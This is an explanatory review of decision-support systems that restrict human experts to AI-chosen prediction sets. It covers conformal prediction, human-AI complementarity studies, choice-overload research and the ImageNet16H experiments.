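# Prediction sets that limit human experts to answers chosen by an AI

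## What it means to restrict an expert to a shortlist

Some decision-support systems use an AI to pick a short list of possible answers and require the person's final answer to come from that list. Suppose a person has to name the object in a blurred photograph, and there are 16 possible answers, including bear, dog, cat, boat and truck. The system might show the photograph with only bear, dog and cat, and the person has to pick one of these even if they think the object is a boat.

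*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) reports a large experiment on a task of this kind, and its terms work for the whole subject. Each possible answer is a label. A classifier is a program, trained on examples with known answers, that gives each label a score for the case at hand, with higher scores for more likely labels. The prediction set is the set of labels that the system offers for one case. The expert is whoever gives the final answer, although in most of the experiments the experts are paid online participants with no special training.

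In a strict system, the expert can answer only with a label from the prediction set. A lenient system shows the same set but lets the expert give any label. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez built both. Their lenient version added an option marked "Other", which let the expert choose from the remaining labels. The sets usually come from conformal prediction, a statistical method that lets the designer choose how often, on average, a set may miss the true label.

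### The trouble with a single recommendation

Most decision-support systems for tasks like this give one label and leave the expert to decide whether to follow it. The expert has to decide again for each case, because a classifier that is right 85% of the time may still be wrong about the current photograph. The expert can make two kinds of mistake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure such behaviour, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

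How well people judge when to trust an AI varies a good deal with the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy constant across several tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%. People who saw the AI's prediction reached 69%, so they would have done better to copy it every time. When the task was to classify images of birds, people alone reached 81%, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at telling when to trust it. This is a guess made after the fact, and a more recent study gives some reason to doubt it, at least as a rule about individuals.

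In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with the help of two AIs, and a team's skill at answering did not predict its skill at using the advice. Middling teams were best at balancing trust and doubt, while one strong team ignored too much good advice and one weak team accepted too much bad advice. Overall, teams missed only 3.9% of their opportunities for help, and the AIs misled them in only 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct. Teams did much worse when agreement pointed to a wrong answer. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to take up correct advice 64.5% of the time, and when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, over-reliance rose above 10%.

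### How often expert and AI together beat both

Complementarity means that an expert and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. This is harder to achieve than making the expert more accurate. For example, a weak expert who follows a strong AI half the time will improve, but will still be less accurate than the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, or −0.27 for decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options). When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46), but when the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI alone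 (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their review in *AutoAnalysis*, covering only experiments with generative AI. They again find that, on average, people working with AI do better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two does better alone (g = −0.35, from 171 results in 54 experiments). Leaving out eight outlying experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20. AI agents searched for and screened the studies and extracted the data, with only small human checks, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. The review also excludes experiments with simple predictive models, so the 2024 figure on decision tasks is probably a closer guide to shortlists drawn up by an image classifier.

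Both meta-analyses average over very different experiments, and neither explains what goes wrong in a particular case. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) come closer to explaining this in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, which uses data from seven clinical studies. In each study, a clinician made a diagnosis alone, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final diagnosis. The last two columns below count the decisions in which the clinician kept a first answer that differed from the AI's.

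| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Kept own answer, rightly | Kept own answer, wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
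| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

Complementarity appears only in the last three rows. A clinician who rightly overrides the AI gets one more case right than the AI would alone, and one who wrongly overrides it gets one fewer. Campagner and colleagues prove that when the AI is more accurate than the human, and the final answer is always the shared one when they agree, the pair beats the AI if and only if right overrides outnumber wrong ones. In the four studies without complementarity, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and their overrides were wrong more often than right.

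Campagner and colleagues use these studies to illustrate their theorems, not as a controlled test. Five of the seven used a simulated AI, and the largest gain comes from the smallest study, with 288 decisions. Still, the pattern agrees with the 2024 meta-analysis, since in all three successes the clinicians did better than the AI before they saw its advice.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez report that in the photograph task, participants working alone were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time. Earlier experiments suggest that if these participants saw the classifier's best guess and then decided for themselves, their accuracy would most likely fall between the two figures, below the classifier's own. A strict prediction set prevents them from overriding the classifier with an answer outside the set, whether that answer is right or wrong.

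A strict shortlist is also one way of dividing the work, since the AI eliminates labels and the expert chooses among the rest. Vaccaro and colleagues observed that in most decision tasks the person and the AI each make the whole decision, and they suspected that results would improve if the AI did only the part at which it is clearly better. Their evidence was weak, because it came from three experiments and the gain was not statistically significant. The 2026 analysis found better joint results where people and AI divided the work, though its authors treat that comparison as exploratory.

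### From one label to all of them

The size of the prediction set determines how much of the decision the expert keeps. If the set holds one label, the AI has made the decision. If it holds every label, the expert works as though there were no AI. In the photograph task, a strict system that always offered only the classifier's top label would produce the right answer 84.8% of the time. If it always offered all 16 labels, experts would be right 76.0% of the time. To achieve complementarity, where the expert and the AI together do better than either alone, sets of intermediate size would have to raise accuracy above 84.8%.

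The size of the set can differ from case to case. A clear photograph might get one label and a murky one five, so the same system decides some cases itself and gives the expert a real choice in others. A system that offered only sets with one label or all of them would amount to deferral, in which either the AI or the expert decides each case. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) points out that the best possible prediction sets may take exactly this form for some classifiers and some kinds of data. For others, the best sets will include some with more than one label but not all of them, and in those cases the AI and the expert both contribute to the answer.

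The size of a prediction set is the number of answers the expert can choose from, and it only roughly measures how hard the choice is. A person looking at a blurred picture of an animal may find it harder to choose between cat and dog than among cat, truck and oven.

### The case for strictness

The same 2022 preprint proposed making the list binding, and its peer-reviewed version appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller also proposed prediction sets for decision support in 2022, but in the lenient form. Straitouri and colleagues claimed that the strict form "does not require experts to understand when to trust the system" to improve their accuracy.

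With a single recommendation or a lenient list, the result depends on the expert's judgement of when to follow the AI. The argument for a strict system is that the expert no longer has to work out when the classifier fails, though they still have to tell bears from dogs. Instead, the designer decides once, for all cases, how often the list may omit the true label. Allowing fewer omissions makes the lists longer, which leaves the expert a harder choice. The designer can look for the best compromise using cases with known answers.

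Straitouri and colleagues state the goal as an inequality. The probability that the expert is right when choosing from the prediction sets should be at least as high as the probability that the expert is right when choosing from all labels:

P(right, choosing from the prediction set) ≥ P(right, choosing from all labels)

A system that always offers every label trivially satisfies this inequality, but they call such a system useless. They therefore look for the system that satisfies it with the highest probability of a right answer. Both sides of the inequality are averages over many cases, so a system can satisfy it and still cause the expert to get some cases wrong that the expert would have got right alone. Finding the best system also requires an estimate of how well experts choose from shorter lists, and that estimate may be inaccurate.

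In 2022 the support for the claim came from simulation. Straitouri and colleagues used images in ten categories that many people had already labelled. They calculated how often people mistook each category for each of the others, then used a formula from the study of consumer choice to estimate what the same people would pick from a shorter list. The classifier alone was right 96.4% of the time and the people alone 94.7%, while the simulated combination reached 99.0%. That would be complementarity, but no real expert had used the system. In the later experiment with photographs, real participants were more accurate with the strict version than with the lenient one.

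The main worry about strict systems is that the prediction set may omit the true label. The expert's answer is then certain to be wrong, even if the expert would have named the object correctly without help.

Straitouri and colleagues respond in a footnote to unease about taking options away from experts. They write that many systems experts use every day restrict their choices under normal operation, and give the example of pilots flying a plane. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez repeat the example and explain that automated systems monitor the environment and prevent the pilot from taking certain actions. The comparison is loose, because a system that blocks a dangerous manoeuvre acts on readings of the aircraft's surroundings, whereas a shortlist excludes answers based on a classifier's guess about what the expert is trying to find out.

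According to the 2022 footnote, the expert should still be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances. This is sensible, but it brings back part of the original problem. To use the switch well, an expert has to notice that the AI's list is wrong, and the strict design was supposed to make that skill unnecessary.

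## How conformal prediction builds the set

A strict system needs a rule that removes labels but rarely removes the true one. Conformal prediction provides such a rule for any classifier, even an inaccurate one. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the method to work by Vladimir Vovk and others in the late 1990s. The version described here, split conformal prediction, dates from 2002.

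### The procedure

The designer starts with a trained classifier that gives each label a probability. The designer also needs a calibration set, which consists of m cases with known answers that played no part in the training. Finally, the designer chooses the miscoverage rate α, the share of cases whose prediction set may miss the true label. The target for coverage, the share of cases whose set contains the true label, is then 1 − α. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez build their sets in three steps:

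1. For each calibration case, subtract the probability that the classifier gave the true label from 1. The result is the conformal score. It is close to 0 if the classifier was confident and right, and close to 1 if it gave the true label almost no chance.
2. Sort the m scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(m+1)(1−α)⌉ as the threshold. The brackets mean that the number is rounded up.
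3. For a new case, subtract each label's probability from 1 and include every label for which the result does not exceed the threshold.

Suppose nine calibration photographs have the scores 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28, 0.35, 0.47, 0.62 and 0.90, and the designer sets α to 0.2. Since (9+1) × 0.8 = 8, the threshold is the eighth score, 0.62. A label therefore enters the set if its probability is at least 0.38. With four possible labels, three new photographs might give these results:

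| Photograph | Bear | Dog | Cat | Boat | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0 | bear, dog |
| Clear | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0 | bear |
| Murky | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.20 | empty |

A different α moves the threshold to another of the nine scores:

| α | Threshold | Lowest probability that enters | Blurred | Clear | Murky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | bear, dog | bear | all four |
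| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | bear, dog | bear | empty |
| 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.53 | bear | bear | empty |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.72 | empty | bear | empty |

Lowering α can add labels to a photograph's prediction set but never removes any, so the set at one value of α contains the set at every higher value. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez later use this nesting to draw conclusions about several set sizes from a single expert answer. The threshold must be one of the m calibration scores, so, as Straitouri and colleagues point out, a designer looking for the best α has only m candidates to compare.

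### What the method guarantees

If X is a new case, Y its true label and C(X) its prediction set, then

1 − α ≤ P(Y in C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(m+1)

Statisticians call this marginal coverage. The lower limit requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent random draws from one unchanging source meet this condition. The upper limit also requires that no two conformal scores are equal.

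The proof uses the conformal score of the new photograph's true label, which nobody can compute until the answer is known. If the ten photographs are exchangeable and there are no ties, this score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth. The set includes the true label exactly when this score is among the eight smallest, which happens 80% of the time.

This also explains the m+1 in the second step. Suppose there are nine calibration cases, α is 0.25, and the designer takes the lowest threshold that admits the true label in at least 75% of those cases. That threshold is the seventh-smallest score, but a new photograph's score is among the seven smallest of ten only 70% of the time. The conformal rule takes 75% of ten instead of nine and rounds 7.5 up to 8, so it uses the eighth score and gives 80%. When α is very small, the rule can require a score that does not exist. With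 α = 0.05, it requires a tenth score, so the system has to offer every label.

The guarantee holds even if the classifier is inaccurate. A poor classifier often gives true labels low probabilities, which raises the threshold and makes the lists longer. The guarantee does depend on new cases resembling the calibration cases, so it can fail if conditions change after deployment.

Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, give a short proof of the known result that any method that reaches the chosen coverage for all exchangeable data must be a form of conformal prediction.

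### What to do with an empty set

The murky photograph poses a practical problem because an expert cannot choose an answer from an empty set. An empty set also always omits the true label, so the system can detect the failure. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez suggest letting the expert choose from all the labels in that case. The method in *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024), a paper on detecting objects in images, adds the classifier's top label instead. Both conventions preserve the lower limit on coverage, because adding labels to a set never removes the true one, but they can push coverage above the upper limit.

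For a strict system, letting the expert choose freely seems better than adding the top label. If the system adds the top label, the expert has to call the murky photograph a bear, although the classifier gives that answer only a 30% chance. The AI then decides alone in some of the cases where it is least sure. The object-detection method does not have this problem because it involves no human expert.

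Empty sets can be common. In *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021), almost 19% of the sets for a breast cancer dataset with two possible labels were empty, and none contained both labels. With the free-choice convention, a strict system using those sets would amount to deferral, because the expert would decide only the cases with empty sets. This might work well. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) points out that if α is 0.2 and 20% of the sets are empty, most of the remaining predictions are probably correct, because the empty sets already account for the expected errors.

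A designer can also avoid empty sets by choosing a small enough α. With 16 labels, the top label always has a probability of at least 1/16, so no set is empty if the minimum probability for including a label is 1/16 or less.

### Coverage on average and coverage for a particular case

Marginal coverage is an average over all cases, so it can hide large differences between them. Suppose 80% of photographs are clear and 20% are blurred. If the sets contain the true label for 95% of the clear photographs and 70% of the blurred ones, overall coverage is 90%. This meets a 90% target, but an expert using the strict system will be wrong on at least 30% of the blurred photographs.

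Conditional coverage is coverage among cases that share some feature. Its most demanding form would require coverage of at least 1 − α for each individual photograph. Tibshirani and colleagues show why no useful method can guarantee this for all kinds of data. When an exact photograph has no chance of recurring, a method with this guarantee must include, on average, at least a fraction 1 − α of all the labels in its set for that photograph. With 16 labels and α = 0.2, the average must be at least 12.8 labels. A system could do equally well by ignoring the photograph and offering all 16 labels 80% of the time and none the rest of the time. This is because the calibration set almost certainly contains no other copy of that exact photograph, so the data cannot rule out a surprising label.

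Conformal prediction can guarantee coverage within groups of cases, such as clear and blurred photographs. The designer defines the groups before looking at the calibration data and computes a separate threshold for each one. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that each group then has coverage of at least 1 − α.

The system can also use a separate threshold for each label, even though the true label of a new case is unknown. To decide whether "bear" enters the set, it compares that label's score with a threshold computed only from calibration photographs of bears, and it tests every other label the same way. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) warns that a single threshold can give very uneven coverage when some labels are much rarer than others.

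Setting a separate threshold for each label takes more calibration data. A label with fewer than about 1/α calibration cases enters every set, whatever the photograph shows. Avoiding this at α = 0.05 takes about 20 cases for each label, or 320 for a task with 16 labels.

Much current work tries to approximate conditional coverage without guaranteeing it exactly. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) argues that designers need sound ways to measure how far a system falls short, since exact conditional coverage cannot be achieved without further assumptions. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) covers the main approximate methods with one theory and describes the subject as underdeveloped for data with complex structure, such as networks.

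### Why the designer cannot simply try every α

The marginal coverage guarantee averages over possible calibration sets as well as new cases, and it assumes that the designer fixes α without looking at the calibration set. But the designer would rather try many values of α on the available data and keep the one that makes experts most accurate. The argument from ranks then fails, because the calibration cases have influenced the choice of α and the new case has not, so they are no longer interchangeable. For example, a calibration set that happens to contain few hard photographs makes short lists look safer than they are.

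Angelopoulos and colleagues pose a similar problem as an exercise. Someone has two models, either of which would give valid sets, and keeps the one with the smaller error on the calibration data. The marginal guarantee no longer holds for that model.

With plenty of labelled cases, the designer can choose α on one batch and compute the threshold on another. Straitouri and colleagues instead use a guarantee for the one calibration set the designer has. It concerns the share of all future cases that the threshold from this set will cover. If the cases are independent and no scores are equal, this share follows a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Its parameters are k and m + 1 − k, where k = ⌈(m+1)(1−α)⌉ is the position of the threshold among the sorted scores.

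In the example with nine calibration cases, the distribution's parameters are 8 and 2, so coverage averages 80% with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. About one calibration set in five would give coverage below 70%. With 999 calibration cases, the standard deviation falls to 1.3 points.

The "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee puts limits on this variation. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set,

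1 − α − ε ≤ P(Y in C(X), given the calibration set) ≤ 1 − α + ε

"Probably" refers to δ, the chance of an unlucky calibration set, and "approximately" refers to ε, the error in coverage. The designer decides how much of each to accept, then works out how many calibration cases are needed. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that with m calibration cases, the chance that coverage falls at least ε below the target is at most e^(−2mε²). By this formula, 600 cases are enough for 95% confidence that coverage is less than five percentage points below the target.

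Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez adopt the PAC version because they intend to optimise α. However, the inequality as written applies to a value of α fixed in advance. For it to hold for whichever value they choose, it has to hold for all m candidates at once. The simplest way to ensure this is to divide δ by m, which raises the number of cases needed from 600 to a little over 2,100.

Straitouri and colleagues divide δ in this way when they estimate how accurate experts will be with each candidate α. Their guarantee for the chosen α rests on those estimates, not on the coverage guarantee. They also found that the best α varied little from one calibration set to another, so the problem may be small in practice.

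### Other scoring rules

The coverage guarantee holds for any conformal score that the designer fixes before calibration, but different scores can produce very different sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method.

Some changes to the score don't change the prediction sets. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) lists 1 minus the label's probability and the negative logarithm of that probability as two common scores for classification. Both rise as the probability falls, so they put cases and labels in the same order and yield the same sets.

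A score based on ranks instead produces sets that differ in size by at most one label. The method in *Trustworthy Classification through Rank-Based Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) uses the calibration set to find a rank r. It always includes the top r − 1 labels and adds the label ranked r only if its probability is high enough. If r were 2, the murky photograph would get one or two labels instead of none, and the clear one would also get one or two. Set size would then be a much weaker indicator of which photographs are hard.

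Tibshirani and colleagues prove that scoring each label as 1 divided by its true probability given the case, with ties broken at random, gives the smallest sets on average among all methods with valid coverage. Like the simple score in the worked example, this score rises as the probability falls. If a classifier's probabilities were exactly right, the simple score would therefore also give the smallest sets, apart from ties. Real classifiers only approximate these probabilities, and the sets grow larger as the approximation gets worse.

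Using the same cutoff for every case tends to keep the average list short by accepting more misses on hard cases. The murky photograph, for example, got no labels because its probability was spread over four of them and none reached 0.38. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for numerical predictions, where the most efficient score narrows the prediction intervals in the noisiest regions and gives up some coverage there. Their proof also measures efficiency by set size alone, but a shorter list is better for a strict system only if people choose more accurately from it.

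## What research on choice says about shorter menus

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez cite research on how people choose, much of it on shoppers, to support the idea that people choose more accurately from shorter lists. The formula that Straitouri and colleagues used in their simulations also comes from research on choice. Shoppers choose between things like jams, where no option is correct, so the findings apply only partly to naming the object in a photograph.

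### Screening before choosing

People with many options often choose in two stages, first screening the options down to a few with a quick test, then comparing those more carefully. Someone looking for a flat might rule out everything above a certain rent and visit the four that remain. Marketing researchers call those four the consideration set. Tversky (1972) described one method of screening, elimination by aspects, in which a person picks a feature, drops every option that lacks it, and moves on to another feature. In the photograph task, a person who sees legs would drop boat and truck.

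*Decision Structuring in Important Real-Life Choices* compares five studies of real decisions and finds that people considered relatively few options. The number of options shrank over time, but the number of criteria did not. Beach (1993), in *Broadening the Definition of Decision Making*, argued that researchers had concentrated on the final comparison and largely ignored how people narrow down the options beforehand. But people can screen options poorly. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) note that people tend to focus on whatever is most prominent and overlook other relevant information.

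Straitouri and colleagues cite Beach, along with Wright and Barbour (1977) and Ben-Akiva and Boccara (1995), to argue that prediction sets suit the way experts already work. The AI narrows the options, which should leave the expert more attention for the final choice.

But it matters who screens the options. Someone who sets a rent limit when looking for a flat can raise it if the cheap flats turn out to be damp. An expert using a prediction set doesn't choose the cutoff, which is a minimum probability from a classifier rather than a feature of the options, such as rent. A strict system also prevents the expert from restoring a label, and the expert may not even know which labels the AI removed. With 16 labels, a person could work this out. In clinical text annotation, medical experts match concepts in medical notes to labels in a very large catalogue, and few could name the missing ones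 from memory.

Screening can also affect how people compare the remaining options. *The effects of screening and task partitioning upon evaluations of decision options* (Van Zee, Paluchowski and Beach, 1992) reports seven experiments on how people use screening information in this comparison. People may treat a criterion as settled once every remaining option has passed it, even though some passed easily and others barely. An expert given an AI's shortlist might even assume that the AI has checked something it never considered.

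### Choice overload

Choice overload is the idea that having too many options makes people less willing to choose, or less happy with what they choose. The best-known evidence comes from experiments by Iyengar and Lepper (2000), which *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) describes in detail. In one experiment, Iyengar and Lepper set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store with either 6 or 24 exotic jams, and gave everyone who approached a coupon for $1 off. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3% of those who saw it bought a jam, compared with 30% of those who saw the smaller one.

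In a second experiment, participants picked one chocolate from a selection of either 6 or 30. Those who chose from 6 rated their chocolate 6.3 out of 7 on average, and those who chose from 30 rated theirs 5.5. At the end, 48% of the group offered 6 took a box of chocolates instead of money as payment, compared with 12% of the group offered 30.

Later attempts to repeat these results failed. Scheibehenne (2008) ran the jam experiment in an upscale German supermarket with 504 people, compared with 249 in the original, and found almost no difference between the displays. Greifeneder (2008) found no difference with exotic chocolates either.

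Scheibehenne and colleagues pooled 63 results from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. They measured each effect as the difference between the small and large menus in standard deviations, with positive numbers indicating overload. The average effect was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. Results varied more than chance would explain, but most of the extra variation seemed to come from a few experiments with very large effects in either direction. Journal articles were somewhat more likely than unpublished studies to report overload.

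The number of options can still matter even though the average effect is near zero. People with expertise or firm preferences did better with larger menus, by about half a standard deviation relative to other participants. In two of the experiments that Scheibehenne and colleagues reviewed, overload appeared only when people had little time, and in another it appeared when people knew they would have to justify their choice.

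Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 results from 7,202 participants and identified four conditions that make overload more likely:

- The options are complex to compare.
- The decision task is difficult, for example because time is short.
- People are unsure what they want.
- People mainly want to save effort.

Once they took these conditions into account, the overall effect of menu size was statistically significant. That result is compatible with an average effect near zero, because larger menus can hurt in some conditions and help in others. Researchers still disagree about how strong the evidence for overload is, but both meta-analyses find that people who know what they want are less prone to it.

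In a 2024 study described in the UCLA Anderson Review, Long and colleagues examined online recommender systems, which pick the products a customer sees. They warn retailers against simply recommending more products and advise them to test which number brings the most profit. These systems are closer to prediction sets than a table of jams is, because software selects the options, but retailers use them to increase profit rather than to find correct answers.

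### From jams to labels

Most overload experiments measure whether people choose anything or how satisfied they are afterwards. A strict system requires the expert to answer, so the jam result has no direct counterpart. Satisfaction could even be misleading, because an expert who sees a photograph of a bear and a list containing only boat and cat may quickly pick cat and feel confident about it.

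Omissions also do more harm in classification. A shopper whose favourite jam is missing can still enjoy another one, but an expert whose list omits the true label is certain to be wrong. A longer menu is more likely to include what the person needs, so shoppers with firm preferences benefit from one, and an expert who would recognise the true label immediately has little to gain from a shorter list.

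The menus also differ in size. The small menus in the 2010 meta-analysis averaged 7 options and the large ones 34, while the photograph task has only 16 labels. An experiment by Shah and Wolford (2007) used a more similar range, offering between 2 and 20 pens. It suggested that extra options help at first and then start to hurt. Scheibehenne and colleagues looked for this pattern across all their data and did not find it.

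Findings about when choice overload occurs probably apply to prediction sets better than estimates of its average size do. Overload requires that no option is obviously best, so a long list should do little harm when the photograph is clear. It should do more harm when several labels seem plausible and the expert is in a hurry. Trained professionals may also cope with long lists better than the paid online participants in most experiments on prediction sets.

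Some studies have measured the quality of decisions as well as how people feel about them. Iyengar and Lepper found that people wrote worse essays when they had more topics to choose from. Scheibehenne and colleagues cite studies in which people with more information made less informed choices. In those studies, the amount of information depended more on the features that described each option than on the number of options. A prediction set shortens the list of labels, but the photograph is just as hard to interpret.

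Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a smaller set never lowers experts' average accuracy as long as it contains the true label, citing Chernev and colleagues, among others. Research on choice overload can't support a claim that strong, so the assumption needs testing with prediction sets.

### The multinomial logit model

To compare possible shortlists, a designer has to predict how accurately people will choose from each one. Testing them all is impractical, since 16 labels can form 65,535 different sets, not counting the empty one. Straitouri and colleagues therefore use a choice model, a formula for the probability that a person picks each label from a given set. Their model is the multinomial logit, one of the most common in research on choice. It gives each label a positive weight, and

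P(picking a label from the set) = weight of that label ÷ sum of the weights of all labels in the set

The weights come from a confusion matrix, a table of how often people pick each label for each true label when they can choose from all of them. Suppose that when the photograph shows a bear, people given four labels pick bear 60% of the time, dog 20%, cat 15% and boat 5%. If the system removes dog, the remaining weights of 60, 15 and 5 add up to 80, and the chance of picking bear becomes 60/80, or 75%.

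| Labels offered | Bear | Dog | Cat | Boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 60% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Dog removed | 75% | – | 18.75% | 6.25% |
| Boat removed | 63.2% | 21.1% | 15.8% | – |

Removing "dog" multiplies every remaining label's chance by 1.25. Removing "boat" helps much less, because people rarely chose it. In this model, the benefit of a shortlist depends on how often people would have picked the removed labels, so an AI could remove a dozen absurd answers without making anyone more accurate.

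The model needs data only from people working without the AI, which makes it easy to use. But in its basic form it gives every photograph of a bear the same weights, whether clear or blurred, and this can exaggerate the benefit of the system. Suppose half the bear photographs are clear and people always get them right. The other half are blurred, and people say bear for 50% of them and dog for the rest. Overall, they are right 75% of the time. Now suppose the AI offers only bear for the clear photographs, and bear and dog for the blurred ones. People never chose the answers it removed, so their accuracy stays at 75%. The model, however, assigns bear a weight of 75 and dog a weight of 25 in every photograph. It predicts 100% accuracy on the clear photographs and 75% on the blurred ones, for an average of 87.5%.

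The error arises because the AI removes "dog" from exactly the photographs where nobody would have chosen it. Straitouri and colleagues also tested a version of the model that distinguishes levels of difficulty, which should reduce the error. Their main simulation with real images used the basic version both to choose the sets and to estimate how well people would do with them, so some of the gain it showed may come from the model.

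### When removing one option changes the others

The multinomial logit assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), a rule that Luce set out in 1959. Under this rule, the relative chances of picking two options are the same in every set that contains both. In the table, people are four times as likely to say bear as cat, whether or not dog is available.

The similarity effect, which Tversky discussed in 1972, violates this rule. When two options are similar, people who lose one tend to switch to the other. In a standard example, commuters are evenly split between driving and taking a red bus. If a blue bus starts running on the same route, IIA implies that each option will attract a third of them. But half will probably keep driving, and the other half will divide between the buses. If the blue bus then stops running, its passengers will mostly return to the red one.

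The same thing could happen with labels. Suppose the 20% of people who call the bear a dog do so because they think they see a pet. If the AI removes dog, they might all switch to cat. Cat would rise from 15% of answers to 35%, and bear would stay at 60%. The multinomial logit predicts 75% for bear, so a designer who relied on it would expect accuracy to rise by 15 percentage points when it would not rise at all. Similarity can also help the expert. If the people who said dog had instead noticed a large, furry animal, they might switch to bear, and accuracy would rise by more than the model predicts.

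Straitouri and colleagues tested how much their system depends on IIA by simulating experts who violated it, while still using the multinomial logit to choose the sets. The parameter p, between 0 and 1, was the fraction of the removed labels' weight that passed to the wrong labels still in the set. In the bear example with dog removed, accuracy would be 75% at p = 0, about 67% at p = 0.5, and 60% at p = 1. At p = 1, a set containing the true label helps experts only if it contains no other label.

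In the test with real images, the simulated experts were more accurate with the system than without it, even at p = 1. Straitouri and colleagues explain that with accurate classifiers, many sets contained only the true label. In those cases the set determined the answer, so the result does not show that shorter lists make choosing easier. The test also leaves out the worse possibility that removing wrong labels could make an expert less likely to pick the true one, which the simulation rules out at every value of p.

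The attraction effect, which Huber, Payne and Puto reported in 1982, could have that result. Suppose a shopper is torn between a cheap camera and a better but more expensive one. Adding a third camera that costs more than the better one and takes worse pictures can make people more likely to buy the better one, because it looks good by comparison. This breaks IIA and also a weaker rule called regularity, which holds that adding an option never makes people more likely to pick one that was already there. Scheibehenne and colleagues point out that choice overload breaks regularity too. In the jam experiment, people could always leave without buying, and 70% did so with 6 jams, compared with 97% with 24.

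If the attraction effect also occurs with labels, removing a wrong answer could make people less accurate. Suppose a photograph of a bear shows a dark, bulky shape that could also be a truck. The shape is clearly too big to be a dog, but having dog on the list might make people look for signs of an animal, and bear would then seem the better fit. If the AI removed dog, more people might say truck. This is a guess, because shoppers can compare the cameras directly on price and quality, and labels have no such features.

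A prediction set can also lead people to violate IIA because its contents give them information. Seeing dog among all 16 labels tells a person nothing new, but if the list contains only bear and dog, the person learns that the AI rated dog as plausible. They may then give more thought to an answer they would otherwise have dismissed.

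## The noisy-image experiments used to test shortlists

A choice model only predicts how people will use a shortlist, so researchers need to check it against answers from people who chose from real prediction sets. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez collected such answers using photographs and a classifier from an earlier experiment that Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) describe in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*.

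### The photographs

The earlier dataset, ImageNet16H, starts with 1,200 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. There are 75 photographs in each of 16 categories, of which five are animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five are vehicles (airplane, bicycle, boat, car and truck) and six are everyday objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven). Steyvers and colleagues distorted every photograph at four strengths, producing 4,800 images. They then asked 145 people to sort 200 images each into the 16 categories and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Every image received at least six answers. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, according to *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021).

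Steyvers and colleagues report 28,997 answers, but Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), who reuse the data in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, give 32,431 from the same 145 people. The lower figure fits the published design better, since 145 people with 200 images each would give 29,000 answers.

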